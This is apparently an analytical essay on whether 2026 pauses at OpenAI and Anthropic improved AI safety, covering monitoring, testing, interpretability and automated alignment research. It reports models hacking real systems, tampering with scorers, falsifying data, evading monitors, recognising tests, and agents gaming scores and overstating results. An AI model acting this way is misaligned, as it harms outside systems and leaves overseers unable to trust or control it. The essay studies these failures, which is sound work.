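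Safety gains can be worth having even if they fade. NASA's deep cuts to the Shuttle workforce came about five years after flights resumed in 1988. If the most dangerous stretch of AI development lasts two or three years, gains that lasted as long as NASA's would cover it. But an AI company with rivals may lose its gains much sooner than NASA, which didn't have to compete against a better Shuttle.

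### OpenAI's two weeks

The halts in spaceflight and aviation lasted 20 to 32 months, while the AI halts of 2026 lasted weeks and stopped only part of each company's work.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company slowed down because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because there was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Many Astra jobs stayed on hold longer, until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express.

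OpenAI reports that it used the time mainly for containment and monitoring. Engineers strengthened the barriers around programs that run model-written code, cut off internet access for more of those programs, and removed shared services that an agent could attack. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which the more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. In the most serious cases, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

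The barriers, like Apollo's new hatch, should keep working without much attention. The monitoring is easier to lose. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a company short of chips would have a constant reason to cut it back. It also depends on staff who are willing to stop a valuable training run at short notice.

Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 54,218 tasks from the company's own coding work. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. The measured rate fell by more than half, but the pause may explain little of the drop, because OpenAI made changes at many stages of Astra's training, including the choice of data long before the pause.

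The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, was less likely to contain incriminating information than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI warns that if later models continue this trend, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

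Unlike NASA's booster joints, AI models may get better at hiding problems, so a monitoring method that works on one model may fail on the next even if everyone at the company stays vigilant. Part of what OpenAI gained in August could therefore lose its value within a generation or two of models.

On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company was evidently still paying attention to safety, but it also still had a problem with models taking unauthorised actions.

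### Anthropic's freeze and its six-week delay

In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which its models train, for about a month. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that staff had been building environments faster than they could check them. Some were impossible to complete honestly, and others rewarded cheating. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs. It also rebuilt its review process and wrote a specification that every environment must meet.

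To see what faulty environments can do, researchers trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with the program that scored it. Anthropic's released models behaved much less badly in the same simulations. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a month's freeze can remove a real cause of dangerous behaviour. However, the experiment does not measure the effect of the freeze, because without it Anthropic would have trained on a mixture of good and faulty environments rather than 80 faulty ones.

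The specification and the new review process look like lasting gains. Human reviewers' attention was already a weak point, because they sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training.

Also in April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria are better than a fixed date because they tie the end of the halt to the state of the work. But in this effort Anthropic had overlooked tests run by outside companies. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during such tests.

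The company then paused the riskier training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks and used the time to build a tool that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of the training had resumed by the end of August. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said that companies should use such time to put serious preventative controls in place, "which still seem to be missing".

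On 30 November Amodei announced another halt. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft.

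Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, though that count presumably includes fixes made before the delay. The clusters and fixes should outlast the delay, but the employees can return to their old teams. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In early December, it was too soon to tell what the delay had achieved.

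Outsiders could not confirm how long the delay was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. There is some evidence against this, because Anthropic told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

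### What outside testers still could not establish

Two outside groups tested Astra's alignment before its release, and neither could say whether it was safe. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing false identities to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside systems in 2 of 500 runs. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning. The institute could not tell whether Astra would also attack real systems or had attacked these only because it correctly guessed they were fake.

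Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

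Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, told listeners that the testers "couldn't tell whether Astra was safe" and that OpenAI released it anyway. That is a stronger claim than the system card's, where Apollo commented only on its own results. Still, OpenAI had already slowed down to improve safety, and a longer testing period would have added little delay by comparison. Three days is a very short time to give one of the few outside groups that could have checked the result.

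At Anthropic, outsiders at first had to rely largely on what the company told them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based solely on the company's own August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began to receive employee-like access in October. Zvi judged at the end of November that the labs were not providing everything "employee-like access" implies, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR, in a separate study, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that the company's redactions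 limited how much detail METR could give.

Both companies also decided themselves when to resume training, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's approval to return the 737 MAX to service. The head of the FAA flew the aircraft before the agency approved it. A company's promise to stop is easier to undo than a regulator's order. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Five months later, its models' break-ins gave it a reason to pause anyway.

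## Which parts of AI safety work can be done quickly?

Companies spent most of the AI halts of 2026 on containment, monitoring and repairs to training environments. Engineers could do much of this in weeks because they already knew how, could divide the work among many people and could soon see whether it had succeeded. Most other safety work lacks at least one of these advantages. A company can work alone on all four areas that Amodei listed for a slowdown, from operations to testing. Basic theory and new laws are much harder to speed up, and they would have to fit into the same year or two.

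### Security and day-to-day care

Operational care includes setting up tests correctly, patching software, restricting access to models and filtering dangerous requests. Anthropic's delay of its Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at hacking, gives some idea of how fast this work can go. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said the company had these models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Meanwhile, selected partners used them to secure their own systems. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

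Work on filters that block requests for help with biological weapons has gone less well. Anthropic wants to miss almost no dangerous requests, so its filters also block many harmless ones, and biologists joke about how restrictive they are. Months of effort have not fixed this. Extra staff may not help much if vaccine researchers and people trying to make weapons ask similar questions.

Companies can measure success fairly well here. They can hire attackers to test their defences and count the biologists they turn away, though they cannot easily count the attackers they miss. The main limit is staff time, which runs short when a new model is always about to arrive. After a conference in the autumn of 2026, Zvi reported in *The Curve Bends You* that the labs were terrified that they were moving too fast to manage even routine fixes. If so, a slowdown would give them time for some of the easiest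 safety work.

### Testing models

Testing looks easy to speed up because many testers can run trials at the same time. In 2026, there were too few trusted testers, and they had too little time. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* noted that METR had a "monopoly on trust" and that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had only $10 million in funding. Apollo had only three days to test Astra. More money and earlier access would fix much of this within a year.

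Another problem with the Astra tests was that the model often recognised them. Misbehaviour is easy to count, but a low count is hard to interpret if the model knew it was being tested. Three months of the same tests would have produced far more data with the same flaw. Testers need situations that a model cannot distinguish from real work. They can make some progress by spending more on realistic detail, but a more capable model may notice smaller clues.

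### Training models to behave

Training methods depend on the same tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before it acted. The share of test runs in which it secretly broke the rules fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A company with enough chips could try many such methods at the same time.

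However, the models often recognised that they were being tested. The researchers showed that this recognition made the models behave better, and could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. More computing power and better access to the best models would let researchers try new methods faster, but unreliable tests would still slow them in learning which methods work. A company that tried methods faster without improving its tests could easily end up with a model that was only better at passing them.

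Some training improvements depend less on behavioural tests. When Anthropic froze its training environments for a month, reviewers could often tell by examining a task that it was impossible or rewarded cheating. The speed of that work depended mostly on how many careful reviewers the company had.

### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability could reduce the dependence on tests by revealing a model's goals regardless of how well it behaves. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compared the goal of this research to an MRI scan for AI and bet that researchers would reach it within five to ten years on their current course, between 2030 and 2035. He worried that AI was advancing too quickly to allow that much time. Fitting the remaining three to eight years of work into a two-year slowdown would require going 1.5 to 4 times as fast. With λ at 0.75, that takes about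 two to six times the effort, which large companies could fund. The forecast is the weak part of this calculation, because nobody has built such a scan for any kind of mind.

Researchers have also had to move away from promising tools. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way of splitting a model's activity into recognisable concepts, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on them after simpler methods did better at spotting harmful requests. A crash programme a year earlier might have put hundreds of people to work on sparse autoencoders.

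Zvi's *AI #191* describes a more encouraging claim from the autumn of 2026, that most individual neurons in a model have a single meaning and that researchers could feasibly label them one by one. Zvi thought the first reactions were overblown but still lowered his estimate of how hard interpretability would be. Labelling neurons is ideal work for a slowdown because thousands of people or machines can do it at once. Researchers would still have to work out the model's aims from the labels, which is a separate problem.

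Researchers can at least test interpretability tools on faults they have planted. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, one group trained a hidden aim into a model and four teams tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. An aim that arises by accident in a more capable model may be harder to find than a planted one.

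### Basic theory

Theorists ask what it would take to trust a system more capable than the people checking it. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate a question while a person judges, in the hope that the honest side has an advantage. In 2020 researchers found a serious flaw in this proposal. A dishonest debater could build an argument so complicated that the honest one could not find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this problem, but its proof needs assumptions that may not hold for every question.

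Researchers took about five years to get from finding the flaw to a partial answer. Few people were working on it, so a larger group might have been faster, but nobody could have predicted when the idea would come. Mathematicians can check the proof, but it is much harder to establish whether its assumptions hold for real models.

AI systems may change this, since they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 2026. But that problem had already been stated exactly, and much of alignment theory consists of working out how to state the problem. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

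### Laws and institutions

Legislators can pass an AI safety law in less than a year. California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, about nine months after it was introduced in January 2025. It was milder than the bill he had vetoed the year before, and Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) goes further by proposing to regulate AI models much as the FAA regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block a release. Such an agency would need inspectors and reliable tests as well as a law, and hiring thousands of inspectors would achieve little before anyone knows what they should look for.

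Private arrangements can be faster. For example, METR's team was working inside Anthropic within weeks of Amodei's promise to admit evaluators. But such promises are also easier to weaken.

Political will may be scarcer than time. Carlsmith calls the lack of it the most central obstacle to serious restraint, but thinks this could change dramatically as AI starts to transform people's lives. Alberto reported that President Trump responded to Amodei's proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins". A year's delay does little to change the mind of someone who believes that, although an election or another serious incident during the year might. It is easy to see whether a law has passed, but we may never know how it affected the risk of catastrophe.

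The crash programmes of the past seem to have packed between two and eleven ordinary years into each year. With that as a rough ceiling, these are guesses at what each kind of work could gain from a year in which people, chips and attention moved to safety:

| Kind of work | What mainly limits its speed | Can people tell whether it has worked? | Ordinary years of progress in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
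| Security and day-to-day care | Staff time | Mostly | 4–10 |
| Testing | Skilled testers and access, then models that recognise tests | Counts are easy to get and hard to interpret | 3–6 |
| Training methods | Computing power and trustworthy tests | Only as far as the tests are sound | 3–6 |
| Interpretability | People and computing power, then ideas | Partly, with planted faults | 2–5 |
| Basic theory | Ideas | Yes for proofs, rarely for their relevance | 1–3 |
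| Laws and institutions | Procedure and political will | Seldom | 1–2 |

The ranges for theory and interpretability are the least reliable, because one good idea could make either much too low. Even so, a slowdown would probably produce uneven progress. A company might end it with excellent security and a thorough testing programme while knowing little more about its models' goals.

### How many years would be enough?

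Amodei hopes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because, in Amodei's view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and in the second pacing essay rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

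Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to have AI speed up the work. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown needed, so Lifland concludes that the time would probably have to come from an international deal.

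In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach such a deal in 2029, and the world puts off superintelligence until 2040. According to a Japanese summary, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*, AI stays at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035. Researchers then spend about four more years under the same cap, learning to train honest AI reliably and to verify that they have succeeded. The scenario is a recommendation, so its dates are weak evidence of how long the science would take, but they do suggest that people who have planned this work in detail would want several years to study expert-level systems.

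The same group also has a plan for a responsible company acting alone with a lead of 1 to 12 months. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, this plan does not ensure a high degree of safety, and a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a worldwide halt to AI development with no fixed end. They argue that developers do not know what aims AI systems acquire in training, and that methods tried only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a superintelligence, since a failure could kill everyone. Carlsmith points out that someone this pessimistic about current methods might prefer to use the halt to find ways of making human researchers more capable before doing ordinary alignment research.

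Carlsmith expects the first few years of restraint to be very valuable, because researchers could pick "low-hanging fruit". He weighs this benefit against the ordinary deaths and other threats to civilisation that would continue during a delay, assuming that safe superintelligence would end both. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. Delay is then worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by a minimum of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks that is easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades.

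How long it is worth waiting depends heavily on the smallest yearly reduction in risk that would justify the wait. If a risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, the yearly reduction drops below 0.75 percentage points after about six years but stays above 0.1 points for about 45. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would stop waiting far sooner than someone who cares mainly about the long future.

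Amodei and Lifland differ partly because they have different targets. On the same assumptions, halving a 20 per cent risk takes about 14 years of research at the usual pace, which a two-year slowdown could supply if research went seven times as fast. Lowering the risk to 1 per cent takes about 58 years of research at the usual pace, or more than eight calendar years at the faster one. A slowdown of a year or two could therefore greatly reduce the risk and still leave it far from small. A commenter on *anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* would rather concentrate on getting the risk from 40 per cent to 20 than on reaching an acceptable level such as 5.

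The same commenter measures the length of a pause by the resources that go to safety, so two years in which half of the researchers and computing power go to safety count as a one-year pause. This measure is better than calendar time if companies are likely to spend a halt preparing their next model.

Different targets cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Amodei also believes the risk can become very small. Lifland thinks Amodei means that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, but admits that Amodei never quite says so.

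### Careless execution or missing science?

Zvi calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence theory of alignment", meaning that careful work and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. If that is right, much of the danger comes from haste, and having more time would reduce it. Engineers who are not rushing can check training environments, find misconfigured tests and read warnings that were previously dismissed. There are many such jobs, and a year is long enough to do much of this work.

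If an essential piece of science is missing, careful work on the problems already listed will not supply it. Suppose the field has a one-in-twenty chance of finding the missing idea in any ordinary year. A two-year slowdown in which research goes five times as fast would fit in ten ordinary years of research, which gives about a 40 per cent chance of finding the idea. Otherwise, the slowdown would end with the central problem unsolved. This is why people who think that science is missing tend to ask for a halt that lasts until researchers find the answer, while people who think the main obstacle is execution are comfortable with a year or two.

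The incidents of 2026 fit both accounts. Claude models broke into real systems during tests that somebody had misconfigured, leaving the internet connected. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than evidence of misaligned goals. According to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticisms Zvi reproduces, the company later walked the letter back. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A correct setup would have prevented the break-ins, but a well-aligned model would not have attacked real companies even with the connection open. Fixing the setup therefore solves the configuration problem but teaches researchers very little about the alignment problem.

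Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts that this will remain true, which seems roughly right. Most of the failures that companies fixed in 2026 had causes that engineers could understand. The failures they struggled to fix, such as models recognising tests and revealing less in their written reasoning, seem to get worse as models become more capable. A year or two of careful work could therefore greatly reduce the danger from systems slightly better than those of 2026. That work would give much less reason for confidence about superintelligence, which Lifland, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly discuss.

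A middle position is that developers should improve alignment and monitoring step by step, while keeping AI systems too weak to defeat the monitoring. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, holds something like this view. The approach needs no major discovery if each step is small enough. But it requires a cap on the rate of progress, and Zvi writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak does not know a good way to set one. If the steps had to be very small, this approach could take as long as the AI Futures Project's timetable.

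### Would the time go on paperwork?

Companies could also waste a slowdown on documents that satisfy a regulator without making AI safer. Westover raises this objection to a popular form of pacing in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must stop development if it fails to. Since nobody knows what a sound safety argument would look like, the auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

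There is already some evidence for this. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy, and Calvin says the compliance document contains no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Zvi describes the two documents as one for the law and one "for real", and doubts that anyone could design a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Amodei defends the separate document as necessary for flexibility. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) also quotes him conceding that Anthropic chooses what to leave out of safety reports that run to hundreds of pages.

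The objection is strongest for testing and regulation, where the product is usually a document. It is weaker for security, where it is clear whether an attacker got in, and for interpretability when a rival team has planted a fault for researchers to find. Organisers could reduce the waste by tying the end of a slowdown to clear results like these, though they would then be tempted to neglect theory and other work that an auditor cannot score.

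### Does good management matter more than length?

Some people doubt that the length of a slowdown matters most. Fist and Khan suggest in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that with the right preparation, society might manage the risks of automated AI research even while capabilities advance faster than they do today. They still want the government to prepare for pacing in case that fails. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that unless someone works this out, frightened policymakers will turn to a flawed version.

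Management matters a great deal for work that people already know how to do. Anthropic's effort in the spring of 2026 overlooked the tests run by outside companies, and another month would not have helped unless somebody had thought to check them. Outsiders would have learned more from OpenAI's two weeks if Apollo had received a few of those days. One well-run year that achieves six ordinary years of work is worth more than two badly run years that achieve four in total.

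Managers cannot shorten an experiment that has to run for a year, or schedule a discovery. And even a well-managed slowdown could end early because of a competitor's decision. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

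Carlsmith would rather have standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to meet them and for regulators to adjust them if unapproved projects are catching up. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers solve alignment and after which the race resumes unchanged. Repeated standards are harder to manage than a single halt, because managers have to keep deciding whether another few months would reduce the risk enough to justify the wait. But managers can also change the plan when they learn that a problem they blamed on carelessness is one nobody knows how to solve.

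## How much could AI systems add as safety researchers?

During a slowdown, AI systems could do safety research alongside people. Many supporters of automated safety research, in which AI systems do most of the work, expect it to raise safety effort far more than hiring could. A company that has trained a model can run many copies of it on the chips it used for training. The copies can work around the clock, and the company can move them from product work to safety overnight. They are also cheap to run. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

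Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Safety work that still depended on people would fall behind. Carlsmith thinks human safety researchers are too scarce and slow, and that a slowdown should mainly make time for safety research on real systems, including research done by AI.

### 15,000 researchers for every month of lead

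A 2023 estimate is based on a scenario in which a cautious group of developers is some months ahead of everyone else. They keep up their pace until going further would carry a serious risk of an AI takeover, then stop and put all their resources into safety. Each month of lead would then provide as much work as 15,000 human researchers could do in 15 months.

The calculation starts with a model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. Those chips could then run enough copies of the model to write about 23 million tokens (short pieces of text) per second. The estimate assumes that 100 tokens achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's work, so the copies would match 230,000 people at any moment. It also assumes that ten copies share the work of one researcher. Each copy writes 50 tokens a second, so a team of ten works five times as fast as a person.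 The team also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months' work in one month. Dividing 230,000 by 15 gives about 15,000.

That division looks like a mistake, because the longer working day should raise the total as well as the speed. The same assumptions seem to give about 46,000 researchers. But the author more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens, so neither total is reliable. The estimate also assumes that the models are safe to use and that nobody steals them.

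Even the lower figure is enormous compared with the field. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* gives 300 as a plausible number of full-time technical safety researchers at about that time, and there were roughly 600 by 2025. It would take 600 people 31 years to do the work that AI systems could do in one month of lead.

Diminishing returns to parallel work reduce this estimate a good deal. They apply to the number of AI researchers but not to their speed, since a researcher who thinks 15 times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. A field of 15,000 researchers is 25 times as large as one of 600. With λ at 0.75, a month of lead would be worth 14 ordinary years, and with λ at 0.5, about six.

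The need to run experiments reduces the estimate much further. The estimate assumes that all the training chips run copies of the AI, leaving none for experiments, and faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week on the available chips. Suppose that labour makes up a third of research effort and computing for experiments the rest, roughly the split for training models. Multiplying labour by 375, as in the estimate, then raises total effort only about sevenfold if experiments get no extra chips. If a slowdown also frees ten times as many chips for safety experiments, total effort rises about 33-fold.

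| What limits the research | Ordinary progress from one month of lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 years |
| Diminishing returns to numbers, λ at 0.75 | 14 years |
| Diminishing returns to numbers, λ at 0.5 | 6 years |
| Diminishing returns and experiments, with ten times the usual chips | 6–14 months |
| Diminishing returns and experiments, with the usual chips | 3–4 months |

In the last two rows, a year of lead is worth roughly 3 to 14 ordinary years, close to what past crash programmes achieved. These rows may be too pessimistic, because nobody knows whether the split between labour and computing would hold after such a large change. Researchers with almost unlimited labour could plan experiments more carefully or choose smaller ones, and some useful safety experiments are very small.

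### Problems with a score

Anthropic has tested AI systems on real alignment problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, the position people would be in if they had to train systems more capable than themselves. They scored each method by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine AI agents closed 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

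The comparison favours the agents, which worked for 800 hours in total. *Takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have beaten them by running as many experiments. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

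Agents duplicate one another's work too. When they chose their own directions, all nine soon settled on a few similar ideas. They made faster progress when the researchers gave each a different starting point. Copies of one model presumably tend to try similar ideas, so λ could be lower for them than for a varied group of people unless someone assigns them different starting points.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and cheating. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. For all ten, the leading method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. For seven of the ten, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an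 average of 6.4 hours.

The people in this experiment could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The fixes may also have made the small models worse at following instructions. Their scores fell in all ten cases, although each drop was within the margin of error.

The same researchers then tried something closer to what a company would do in a slowdown. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found training data that brought the model most of the way to the released version's score on a measure of alignment, reaching 65 per cent compared with 72 per cent. Sonnet was working directly towards this measure, so the score probably overstates how much it improved the model's alignment.

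### Problems without one

Agents have done much worse when they had to judge for themselves what was worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

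The agents did all the engineering without help, and they began with ideas much like those of the original researchers. But they tested them only on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written the work, but they were confident in their verdicts.

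*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, also failed to match it.

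The agents in the Epoch test had a score too, which shows that having one is not always enough. They were trying to improve on a strong existing method, which is harder than correcting obvious faults in a small model. The standard was also high, because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human teams with the same chips would probably not have found it either.

AI has improved very fast in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the hardest part of the FrontierMath test in early 2026. By June, Fable 5 scored 88 per cent. Proofs give developers a reliable training signal, which most safety research does not. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main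 difficulty in alignment research is now turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing which ones matter, rather than carrying out the research. Africa did not expect AI to replace human judgement in those tasks within 18 months.

The failures could soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But most of the tasks are in software, where success is fairly easy to recognise. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028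 (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*).

The models of late 2026 seem more likely to speed up safety research by a small multiple than by a huge one. If agents make half of the research ten times as fast and do nothing for the rest, safety research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. If they also double the speed of the other half, it goes 3.3 times as fast. A company would gain more by making agents slightly better at the half where tasks are vague than by running ten times as many of them on the half they already do well.

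### Who checks the research?

The most important result of safety research is a judgement about whether a model is safe to build or release. Nobody can test that judgement by releasing a dangerous model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could therefore convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone.

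One reason is that developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems doing research may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers will not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that lets the model being tested recognize the test. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

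The results may also all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and ten studies all suggest that it is not. A safe model would pass every study, while a dangerous one would have a 50 per cent chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.1 per cent. But if they share an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and any model would pass all ten studies if it were false, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent. Copies of one AI researcher are especially likely to share such an assumption, and running more copies will not reveal that it is false.

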